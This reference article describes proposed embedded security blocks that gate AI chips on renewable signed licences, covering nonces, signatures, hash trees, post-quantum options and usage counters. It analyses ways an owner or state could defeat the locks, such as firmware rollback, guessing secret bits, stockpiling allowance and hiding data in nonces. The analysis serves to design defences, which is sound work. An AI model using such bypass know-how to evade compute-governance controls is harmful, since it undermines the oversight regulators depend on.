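# Embedded security blocks that count authorised computation on AI chips

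## What the blocks are for and where the idea came from

Embedded security blocks are small circuits that would let an AI chip run only while an outside authority keeps renewing its permission. James Petrie proposed them in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), and no known AI chip contains them. Thousands of blocks would sit among the chip's working parts, each controlling a small but necessary piece of its circuitry. Each block stores a number, the usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. A licence, which is a message of approval that the block can authenticate, raises the allowance by a stated amount, and each operation the block lets through lowers it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the circuitry it controls (its gated logic), and the chip's computations go wrong until a new licence arrives.

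An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon, called a die. Companies train large models on thousands of these chips, which makes the chips a convenient place for a government to apply rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons: large training runs need sites that use a lot of power and that outsiders can detect, a state can deny people access to chips, and the number of operations in a run can be measured and roughly indicates what the resulting model can do.

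### Control after the sale

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions bind the seller at the time of sale but have little effect afterwards. Ansari observes that they depend on being able to check who is using a chip and to notice when buyers route one through a third country, but provide no way to do either. Front companies exploit this gap. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese firm Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through such companies.

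Requiring licences makes a chip less valuable to anyone who obtains it illegitimately. A thief is not entitled to a licence, and a stolen chip loses any remaining allowance once it is unplugged, because the allowance resets to zero at power-on. Smuggling is harder to counter, since the front company that bought the chips can keep applying for licences and lie about where the chips are. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) relies on inspections, in which a regulator visits the buyer and stops issuing licences for any chips it finds missing. Licensing would therefore disable smuggled chips only after someone had detected the smuggling by other means.

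Licensing would also let a government change its mind about chips it had already approved. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that an ordinary way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" for contingencies of this kind. It would combine licences with hardware caps on the number of operations, a global registry of chips and export controls, so that states could stop training runs above an agreed size. They do not assume that the political will or the finished technology exists yet.

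Petrie makes each block a deadman's switch, which halts the chip unless the authority keeps renewing its licence. An "off" signal would fail against the chips that matter most, because nobody can reliably transmit to a chip in an unknown place, inside a shielded room, with no internet connection. The design also makes honest owners depend on the authority for renewals, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days to prevent an interrupted connection from immediately stopping legitimate work.

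### Licences, signatures and nonces

A prepaid electricity meter works on the same principle. A household buys credit, the meter deducts from it as the household uses electricity, and the power shuts off when none is left. If the credit came as a paper slip that somebody carried from the power company to the meter, a dishonest household could forge a slip or reuse a genuine one.

A digital signature prevents forgery. It is a code that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company signs each slip with its private key and the meter contains only the public key, so taking the meter apart would not help a burglar produce new slips. A nonce, which is a number used only once, prevents a slip from being reused. The meter displays a new random number with every request, and the company copies that number onto the slip before signing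 it. The meter accepts only a slip with the number currently on display, so it rejects old slips.

In Petrie's scheme, the slip corresponds to the licence and the power company to the authoriser, which holds the signing keys. Petrie does not specify who the authoriser would be, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. The chip's owner would normally pass the numbers and licences between the chip and the authoriser, and in an emergency somebody could carry them on a storage device. Writers on the subject call such schemes offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection.

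Cryptography cannot stop someone from physically bypassing a security block, much as a household might wire around its electricity meter. Much of the later engineering addresses this problem.

### From one lock to thousands

The idea of licensing AI chips in this way took shape in January 2024, when two American research organisations published reports on it. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses" for the AI chips in data centres. A dedicated security module on each chip would block the chip from operating without a current key from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as commercial software requires a product licence. Chips already restrict what their owners can do. An iPhone, for example, blocks its owner from installing unauthorised applications. But manufacturers do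 not typically design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The three estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to complete the remaining work, and suggested starting with firmware updates and hardening the hardware in later generations of chips.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a similar scheme in the same month. According to Ansari's summary, a chip whose licence expired would fall back to 1% of its computing performance. The RAND group compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that Intel already uses to lock and unlock features of its processors.

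Both reports were broad surveys that gave little detail on any particular design. In April 2024, Petrie described one in detail, choosing the version that could be ready soonest. It would update the chip's firmware, the low-level software that loads at startup, so that the chip counted clock cycles against a signed licence and halted when the licensed cycles ran out. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support this within a year if they had a few fairly common security features, which Nvidia's public documentation suggested the H100 had.

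The faster firmware version was less secure because one piece of firmware decides for the whole chip, so an attacker who gets past it can bypass the licensing entirely. Petrie described how attackers could load older firmware from before the licensing scheme, tamper with the wires that carry the usage reading, or disable the step that halts the chip. If an officially signed release had a flaw, attackers could exploit it indefinitely on any chip whose owner had not updated past it. Petrie conceded that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but defended it on the grounds that such attacks are expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

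In August 2024, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed moving the rules into added hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In the version that Ansari describes, a separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out of the AI chip. The enclosure protects better than firmware does, but it is still a single barrier, and Ansari calls the processor a single point of failure.

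The embedded blocks of September 2025 spread the licence check over thousands of independent circuits instead of relying on a single barrier. Defenders of computer systems are normally at a disadvantage because they must stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because an attacker must defeat all of them, or at least most, without damaging the working logic beside each one. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

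This reversal holds only to the extent that the blocks fail independently. A stolen signing key would unlock all of them at once, and a flaw in a shared design might do the same. Petrie proposes mixing several different designs on each chip and dividing the key among independent parties. Redundancy on the chip also does little to address the complaint in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* that kill switches create single points of failure. The company is worried about central controls that an adversary could exploit, and ten thousand blocks under one key still have a central control.

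### Whom the design has to stop

According to Petrie, the main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, which implies that a handful of unlocked chips is tolerable. The European Union's AI Act helps explain why. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second at its peak. By a calculation made for this reference, which assumes that training achieves 40% of that peak, 10,000 such chips would pass the EU's threshold in about a month, while 100 would need almost eight years. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the operations that a given capability requires, so the number of unlocked chips that a regulator can safely ignore should fall over time.

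The goal also includes preventing anyone from using the blocks to shut out a legitimate owner, secretly leak data from the chip or alter its computations.

The main attacker Petrie considers is a covert, non-governmental project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips in bulk without being noticed. For 10,000 chips, that budget allows $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block if each chip has 10,000 blocks. These figures were again calculated for this reference, and they leave nothing for buying the chips. Ten dollars would pay for very little work on a block if each one had to be altered separately with a focused ion beam, a machine that edits circuits with a stream of charged particles. Unlocking the chips would be much easier if the attacker could spend the whole $1 billion on a single flaw common to all the blocks.

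The more ambitious case is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chip, may know of weaknesses in the cryptography that it has kept secret, and may already have the tools and staff for sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, and need not make it impossible. That seems right for a government that wants to be seen keeping a treaty. But evidence of tampering is of little use against a state that tampers openly, so the lock itself has to withstand the attack.

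### How far the work has got

Ansari's April 2026 survey grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Petrie's blocks appear under three of them. Ansari grades two, on-chip metering and hardware-embedded off-switches, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. The third, remote attestation (a chip's signed proof of its own state to a distant party) using cryptographic licences, gets the same grade where it has to resist determined attackers, but "near-term" where it only builds on security features that commercial chips already have. Ansari based the grades on the literature, preferring the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and tested no hardware. Ansari credits the blocks with redundancy but has reservations about using them for metering, because they are exposed across the chip with no common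 protective boundary. Ansari would rather adapt the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips for cooperative domestic regulation, and use an enclosed guarantee processor for international agreements.

Working versions of related ideas have appeared since. In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a module that disables or slows a graphics processor when an authenticated trigger arrives, and verified it in circuit code on two small processor designs. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles. Unlike Petrie's main design, Forzani's uses a single module with a secret key stored inside it, which gives an attacker a single target and a key to extract.

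In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma and Forzani worked with two Princeton colleagues on slowing a chip instead of stopping it completely. They cut the performance of a simulated Nvidia A100 by up to 80% by restricting parts of its memory system. They assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, even an adversary with physical possession of it.

The newest of these prototypes runs on a physical device. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The gate sits between the processor and an accelerator and releases each approved job once. With a language model running, it released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones. Physical attacks were also out of scope.

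There is now decent evidence that a small circuit can authenticate a message and reject a repeated one with modest overhead, which was the less doubtful part of Petrie's proposal. The proposal uses thousands of these circuits to resist an attacker who has physical possession of the chip, and none of the three projects tests whether they would. Work on the blocks seems to have continued, since Ma and Forzani cite a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos entitled *Security Block Architecture*. As for chips on sale, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described even the simpler CNAS licence as a proposal in September 2026.

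## How a block requests and checks a licence

When a block needs more allowance, it generates a nonce of 128 random bits and stores it until an answer arrives. Other logic on the chip gathers the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser, normally through the chip's owner. Petrie suggests that a small control processor, like those already on Nvidia's chips, could gather the nonces. If the authoriser approves the request, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key and sends the licences back by the same route. Each block checks the signature on its own licence and, if the signature is valid, adds the stated amount to its allowance.

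Only the block needs to be secure. A corrupted control processor could lose, delay or mix up licences, but it has no key to make them, so it could only leave blocks halted. In El-Hadedy's prototype, untrusted software likewise carries each approved job to the gate and can withhold the job but not change it.

The main design uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The private key is a very large number, d. The public key, Q, is the point on the curve reached by adding a fixed point, G, to itself d times. Calculating Q from d is quick, and the scheme is secure as long as nobody can work out d from Q. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. To check one, the block first hashes the message, reducing it to a short number, e, in a way that prevents anyone from finding another message with the same result. It then computes the point (e/s)G + (r/s)Q, using whole-number arithmetic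 that wraps around at a fixed value, and accepts the licence if the point's horizontal coordinate matches r.

The signed message has to include the amount as well as the nonce, or the owner could increase the amount on a genuine licence. The block also has to discard the nonce once it has accepted a licence. Otherwise the owner could submit the same licence repeatedly and raise the allowance each time.

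Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, numbers the licences instead. Each licence names a chip and carries a serial number, which must be higher than any the chip has already used. This requires permanent memory that an attacker cannot reset to an earlier state, and Petrie thought existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for this. Owners could also stockpile numbered licences and keep running their chips after a regulator stopped issuing them. With random nonces, the block needs no record of old licences, and stockpiling fails because the block accepts only a licence that answers its current request.

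### Why a block halts when it hears nothing

The blocks are deadman's switches that fail closed, so a cut cable, a blocked message or a power failure has the same result as a refusal. Forzani's module instead acts only when its 64-byte trigger appears in the chip's memory traffic. That design suits an operator who wants to stop a misbehaving AI system and can ensure the trigger arrives, but not a regulator dealing with an owner who would block it.

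Because the block fails closed, everyone who uses the chips depends on the authoriser's keys. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Issuing a new key pair would not restore them, because the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

Petrie prefers this to writing the key into antifuses after manufacture, when somebody could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. Since the chip holds no other key, photographing the circuit layer by layer or measuring its power use during a check would not help anyone forge licences. El-Hadedy's gate and Forzani's module each have a secret key to protect. But a block that stores no secret cannot prove its identity, which limits what a regulator can learn from its count.

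### The chance of a repeated nonce

An old licence can be reused only if a block happens to draw a nonce that the authoriser has already signed. To estimate the chance of this, Petrie divides the number of past licences by 2^128, the number of possible nonces. He assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of use, and gets a total of 36 trillion licences. These numbers multiply to 3.65 trillion. A total of 36 trillion would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip.

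The slip makes no practical difference. Since 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^-26 with 1,000 blocks per chip and 10^-25 with 10,000. Even the chance that any two of the 36 trillion nonces ever match is about two in a trillion (calculated for this reference).

These odds depend on the nonces being properly random. If an attacker could disturb the random number generator until it produced only 2^45 different values, or about 35 trillion, an archive of all 36 trillion old licences would contain an answer to most new requests. Petrie would generate the bits with several ring oscillators, small loops of logic gates whose timing varies slightly with electrical noise, and combine their outputs. The result stays unpredictable as long as the sources are independent and at least one of them is unpredictable. An outsider would still find it hard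 to verify that the generator on a finished chip was sound, which is one reason Petrie also sketches a block without one.

### Traffic and signing load

A nonce takes up 16 bytes, and an ECDSA signature on a common 256-bit curve takes up 64. By this report's calculation, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kB of nonces and receive about 640 kB of signatures in each round of licensing. Petrie gives the output as roughly 10 kB, which is closer to the 16 kB that 1,000 blocks would produce.

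Any network could carry this much data, but some owners would object to sending it at all. Companies may keep sensitive data centres air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), and Petrie acknowledges that exporting nonces could raise concerns about leaks. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an inspector could not tell whether a sabotaged chip was hiding stolen information in its nonces. At two rounds a day, a site with 10,000 chips would export 3.2 GB of nonces daily, enough to smuggle out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in about ten months (again calculated for this reference).

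The authoriser has more work to do. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, two rounds a day require 20 billion signatures, or about 230,000 a second. Ordinary servers could manage that, but Petrie wants to keep the keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use them. Both precautions would slow signing. Longer licences would reduce the rate needed, to about 39,000 signatures a second with one round every three days. Restarts would add to the load, because a chip loses its whole allowance when it powers off.

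### Signing many nonces together

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, would remove most of this burden. A computer hashes the nonces in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single 32-byte value remains, called the root. The authoriser signs only the root. Each block receives the signature and the few intermediate hashes that connect its nonce to the root. It recalculates the root from its nonce and these hashes, then checks the signature. The computer that builds the tree does not need to be trusted, because nobody can connect a false nonce to a signed root without breaking the hash function.

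With one tree per chip, the authoriser would sign about 23 times a second instead of 230,000. Each chip's request would shrink from 160 kB to 32 bytes, and the reply from 640 kB to 64 bytes. Each block would need the signature and 14 intermediate hashes, which total 512 bytes, or about 5 MB for the whole chip, but most of this data would stay on site. An air-gapped site could build the tree on a computer it trusts, so a sabotaged chip would have almost no room to hide data in the request. These savings were also calculated for this reference.

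If the authoriser signs only the root, it can no longer see how many nonces are in the tree. An owner could add the nonces of a hundred smuggled chips to the tree of one approved chip and license them all with one signature. The blocks could limit this by accepting only nonces that are exactly 14 steps below the root, since a tree has room for at most 16,384 nonces at that depth. A chip with 10,000 blocks would still leave room for more than 6,000 blocks from other chips, so designers would do better to choose a number of blocks that nearly fills the tree.

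### Doubts about elliptic curves

ECDSA looks like a riskier choice now than it did in 2025, when Petrie described it as extensively used and validated. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards.

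The suspected weakness is mainly in elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions from specialists. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older public-key method.

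If Valsorda is right, somebody could eventually calculate the private key from the public key built into every chip and sign unlimited licences for every block that uses that key. No software update could fix this, because both the key and the algorithm are part of the circuit. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the NSA's advice that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. Replaceable keys would be dangerous in a security block, though, since anyone who found a way to install a new public key could install their own. The designers therefore have to choose the key and algorithm carefully before manufacture. Petrie anticipated some of this and recommended that each chip mix blocks with different algorithms, several of them quantum-resistant.

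### Quantum-resistant signatures

Quantum-resistant signatures are much longer than ECDSA's, and the circuits that check them are larger. The main US standard, ML-DSA, relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA signatures are 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes long, depending on the security level, according to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026). Falcon, another lattice scheme, has shorter signatures. SLH-DSA signatures are very long, but the scheme relies only on hash functions.

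The circuit sizes below, except the one for ECDSA, come from a comparison of published chip designs in *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (2026). They are given in gate equivalents, a unit equal to the size of one simple logic gate.

| Scheme | Based on | Smallest standard signature | Published circuit size | Clock cycles per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (256-bit curve) | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | About 9,000 (smallest designs) | Not compared |
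| Falcon | Lattices | 666 bytes | 116,000 | 260,000 |
| ML-DSA | Lattices | 2,420 bytes | 116,000 to 244,000 | 590,000 to 650,000 |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | 73,000 to 403,000 | 440,000 to 2.9 million |

The table leaves out one ML-DSA design of 13.7 million gate equivalents, which extends a general-purpose processor. The remaining sizes are only a rough guide, because only some include memory or a processor. Even the smallest is about eight times the size of the ECDSA circuit. A purpose-built block could probably be smaller, since these designs also generate keys and sign messages, which a block never does. It could also be slow, since the slowest check in the comparison took 18 milliseconds, which hardly matters when checks happen twice a day. *LEAF* (Coulon, Xiong and Xie, 2025) already presents a lightweight circuit that only checks Falcon signatures.

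Memory may be a bigger obstacle than logic. lowRISC's *A side-channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes a version of ML-DSA for an open-source security chip. This version checks a signature in about 300,000 cycles, but needs 16 KiB of memory for instructions and 32 KiB for data. By a calculation made for this reference, the data memory alone would take about 1.6 million transistors at six per bit, which is about 40 times Petrie's estimate for an entire block. Part of that memory is used for signing, so a block that only checked signatures would need less.

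Signing each nonce separately would also require a lot of computation from the authoriser. *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025) gives signing times of 0.65 milliseconds for ML-DSA and 131.9 milliseconds for SPHINCS+, the scheme that became SLH-DSA. At 230,000 signatures a second, the authoriser would need about 150 processors for ML-DSA or 30,000 for SPHINCS+ (calculated for this reference). With one hash tree per chip, three or four processors could handle even SPHINCS+.

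The newer schemes have also been tested for less time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how an AI model took about 60 hours to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Otto reports that later work by the company also weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. That work gave no practical way to break the standard, but it left the company somewhat less confident in the standard's long-term security. These results are a reason to use signatures that depend only on hash functions in at least some of the blocks.

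LMS and XMSS are hash-based schemes with shorter signatures than SLH-DSA, but each key can sign only a fixed number of messages. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) lists LMS versions that allow 2^10 or 2^15 signatures per key, of about 1.5 to 2.7 kB each. The XMSS versions in *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (2025) allow up to 2^20 signatures per key, with signatures of about 2.8 kB at the usual hash length.

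An authoriser that signed every nonce separately would use up 2^20 signatures in less than five seconds. If it signed one hash tree of nonces per data centre instead, we calculate that the same key could serve about 290 sites twice a day for five years. The blocks would then need little beyond a hash circuit and some control logic, which makes this the most attractive quantum-resistant option in theory. However, it complicates the backups that Petrie recommends, because these schemes become insecure if the signer uses the same one-time key twice, which could happen after restoring an old backup.

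### Blocks that rely on fewer assumptions

Petrie also sketches three other designs, each of which omits something the main design depends on: random numbers, public-key cryptography, or cryptography altogether.

The block without random numbers makes each nonce from its permanent ID and a counter. It advances the counter by burning one antifuse for every licence it uses, so the count survives a loss of power. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. El-Hadedy's gate also uses a rising number to reject old approvals, but it keeps the number in ordinary circuitry that a reset clears, so this protection works only if an attacker cannot reset the circuitry.

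Burning an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie admits that an attacker might cut off that supply. The counter would then stop advancing, and the owner could use the same licence forever. The block could guard against this by burning the antifuse first, checking that it had changed, and only then raising the allowance. Counters also bring back the stockpiling problem. An owner can work out next year's nonces today and request licences for them, so the authoriser has to track each block's counter and refuse requests for nonces it has not yet reached.

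Another variant keeps the random nonces but replaces the signature with AES-256, a standard cipher in which both sides hold the same key. The authoriser encrypts the nonce, and the block does the same calculation to check the answer. AES has resisted attacks well so far. Anthropic's researchers improved an attack on a version of AES-128 with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, but the attacker would first need encryptions of 2^105 messages of their own choosing. A chip owner could get some by sending the authoriser made-up nonces, but only a few a day.

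This variant again requires the chip to store secret keys. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that an extracted key would unlock only one block. The authoriser would have to store all the keys, which would take 320 GB for a million chips (calculated for this reference).

The last variant uses no cryptography. While the chip is still in a trusted facility, the manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into each block's antifuses and gives the authoriser a copy. To request a licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. No mathematical discovery would break the scheme, but it becomes less secure with use because every licence reveals part of the secret. Petrie therefore suggests monthly licences for these blocks and allows for about 100 over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

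### How long the secret bits would resist guessing

Petrie reasons that an attacker who knows half the bits would know about 25 of the 50 in any request and have to guess the other 25, which would take about 2^25 attempts. If the block allows one attempt per second, the attacker would need roughly a year.

This underestimates the attacker, because the number of unknown bits varies between requests and guessing is far easier when few are unknown. The attacker has a one-half chance of knowing any given bit and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time, so the chance of getting it right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At one attempt per second, with new positions each time, a correct guess would take about 20 days on average. This calculation and the ones that follow were made for this reference.

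The assumption that 100 licences reveal half the secret, or 5,000 bits, is pessimistic. Random requests overlap, so 100 licences would typically reveal only about 3,900 different bits, and guessing would then take a little over two years. But a patient owner could get much closer to 5,000 by having the block generate many requests and forwarding only those that cover new positions.

The block should also choose new positions after every failed attempt. If it instead kept the same 50 positions until asked for new ones, an attacker could keep asking until no more than 12 of the bits were unknown, then try every combination. This would take a little over two hours if the attacker knew half the secret and each request or guess took one second.

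A correct guess opens only one block, and the attacker needs all of them open at the same time. If a chip had 10,000 such blocks and the attacker worked on them in parallel, the last would open after about 200 days on average. If a block's allowance falls only when the chip performs operations, the attacker can leave the chip idle until every block is open. If it falls with time and can never exceed one month's worth, nearly a quarter of the blocks would be shut at any given moment, and the chip would remain unusable.

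## The usage allowance: what is counted and when it runs out

Under Petrie's four rules, the usage allowance starts at zero at power-on, rises by the stated amount with each valid licence, and falls by one with each authorised operation. The gated logic stops when the allowance reaches zero.

The allowance measures work, so a chip that is powered on but idle keeps its allowance. Losing power erases the allowance, which penalises a thief but also an honest operator who has a power cut. After every restart, every block needs a new licence. The parts of the chip that collect nonces and deliver licences must work without any gated logic, because none of it runs until the licences arrive.

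Long licences protect a data centre against network failures only while the power stays on, because a chip loses its allowance when it restarts. If a storm cut both the power and the network, the data centre would stay idle after the power returned until somebody sent out the chips' nonces and brought back new licences, by satellite or on a storage device. The owner could not request these licences in advance, because the chips create the nonces only after restarting. Many processors also cut power to regions they are not using, and a security block in such a region would lose its allowance each time unless its counter had a constant power supply.

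Keeping the allowance through a power cut would require rewritable permanent memory that outsiders cannot write to, as Petrie pointed out in 2024. With ordinary memory, an attacker could copy the contents while the allowance was high and restore them after spending it. Starting the allowance from zero after each power cut removes the need for this protected memory, because an attacker who resets the block only loses their own allowance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests that chips that must keep records of their work could hold those records in memory by staying powered continuously.

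### No ceiling on the allowance

Petrie's paper sets no upper limit on the allowance. Each valid licence adds to the existing balance, and the four rules don't stop an owner from requesting another licence immediately. Random nonces prevent owners from stockpiling licences, but an owner could still stockpile allowance by loading licences onto a chip now and leaving it switched on.

The authoriser could try to issue each chip no more allowance than it can use, but it would struggle to enforce this because a random nonce does not identify the chip that generated it. An owner could report a restart that never happened and ask for a fresh round of licences. If a chip gained one surplus day of allowance a week, it would have 52 spare days after a year, provided it never lost power. Maintenance restarts would erase some of these reserves, but an owner preparing for a cut-off would avoid restarting.

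A cap on the allowance, enforced by the block, would solve most of this. When a licence arrived, the block would add the stated amount to the allowance, up to the cap. Alternatively, the new licence could replace the old allowance, though an owner who renewed early would lose the remainder. Either rule needs very little circuitry, and a real design should include one of them.

Without a deliberate cap, the only limit on the stored allowance is the size of the counter. A block that authorises one operation per clock cycle at 2 GHz uses 1.73 × 10^14 operations a day. A 47-bit counter can hold only 1.41 × 10^14, so a day's allowance needs 48 bits. A full 48-bit counter would last 39 hours, which is a reasonable ceiling as long as the counter stops at its maximum. If it wrapped around to zero, it would cut off an owner who had renewed early. Rounding up to 64 bits, a standard size, would leave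 room for 292 years of allowance. These figures, and others in this section without a named source, are this reference's own calculations.

### Thousands of separate counts

Each block counts only the operations that pass through its own gated logic, and no part of the chip keeps a total across blocks. Two blocks with the same allowance can therefore run out at very different times. If block i has an allowance of A_i operations and its logic performs r_i operations per second, it runs out after A_i / r_i seconds. The chip stops working properly when the first block runs out, so its running time is the smallest A_i / r_i of any block.

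Petrie mentions addition logic and the switches that route data as possible gated logic. Suppose an adder is busy in 60% of the cycles of a 2 GHz chip and a switch in 5%. The adder then performs 1.2 billion operations per second and the switch 100 million. If both blocks receive an allowance of 1.73 × 10^14 operations, the adder's block runs out after 40 hours, while the switch's block could last 20 days. When the adder's block runs out and the chip stops, the switch's block still has 92% of its allowance.

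This surplus grows with every round of licences. After ten rounds, the switch's block would hold enough allowance for another six months. An attacker who bypassed only the busiest blocks could then run the chip for those six months without bypassing the others. Equal allowances would therefore weaken the protection that comes from having thousands of blocks.

To prevent this, the allowances have to match the type of block. The authoriser could write a different amount into the licence for each type, but it would have to rely on the owner to report which nonce came from which type. It would be safer to build the conversion into the blocks. A licence would grant, say, one day, and each block would convert that into a number of operations at a fixed rate for its type. A single amount would then suit the whole chip, which fits well with signing one hash tree of nonces per chip. If designers rounded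 the rates to powers of two, the blocks could convert by shifting binary digits and would not need a multiplier.

Even fixed rates would not match demand perfectly, because training a model and answering users' questions use the adders and switches in different proportions. Each rate would have to allow for the heaviest legitimate use of that type of block, so blocks that were used less would still build up a surplus, although a cap would keep it small.

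### The firmware design's single meter

Petrie's 2024 firmware design avoids these mismatches by keeping a single count of clock cycles for the whole chip. Each licence is a small file that sets how many cycles the chip may use.

When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and then looks in permanent memory for an unused licence. It checks the licence's chip ID, serial number and signature, and checks that the number of cycles is reasonable (not negative, for example). The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from changes. The chip then records the serial number in secure memory, adds the licensed cycles to its meter and begins work. The meter counts down with each cycle, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message to request more licences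 and does not compute.

The chip ID stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips. The owner must be able to read the ID to apply for a licence, but must not be able to change it. If a chip has no permanent ID, Petrie suggests generating one at random and storing it in the secure memory.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last 5.8 days at 2 GHz. A chip that ran continuously would use about 315 such licences in five years. If recording each one burned a fuse, an existing chip might run out of spare fuse bits, in which case Petrie proposes larger licences. With 100 spare bits, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover the five years. Restarts make the shortage worse, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence and must burn another fuse to begin the next.

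The firmware design handles interruptions better than the embedded blocks do. A chip can store several licences and start the next one by itself after a power cut, even with no connection to the regulator. However, this also lets owners stockpile licences. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation before issuing more, meaning a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier licences.

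For chips without suitable secure memory, Petrie sketched a different procedure in 2024. Each time the chip started, it would generate a request containing random data and compute nothing until the regulator had signed the request. A year later, the embedded blocks used essentially the same procedure.

If there is only one meter, attackers also have only one thing to tamper with. AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, and Petrie suggests comparing them and discarding the remaining allowance if they don't match. He would also tie the allowance check to operations that the chip has to perform often, so that an owner could not run the chip in a way that skipped the check.

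### Choosing a unit

Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use, which are easy to write regulations about. The design only had to switch chips on or off, so it did not need a finer measure. The meter also does not have to recognise what the chip is doing, so Petrie thought the change would be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to tell one kind of work from another. The weakness of counting cycles is that a single cycle can contain anything from no useful arithmetic to about half a million operations on an H100 at its peak.

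*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the alternatives the RAND group had considered, including energy, data moved to and from memory, and traffic between chips. Some of these reveal more about the work than a count of cycles does. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, suggests that the chips are training or running one model together. Metering several quantities would make tampering harder and let regulators change the rules if AI development came to depend on different resources.

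**Floating-point operations** are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. Laws such as the EU's AI Act set their thresholds in this unit, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would issue licences in it. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, and extra logic could compare them with a licensed maximum. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a hostile owner. A count of floating-point operations would also miss matrix multiplication done with whole numbers, which many chips perform even faster, so the licence would have to cover both.

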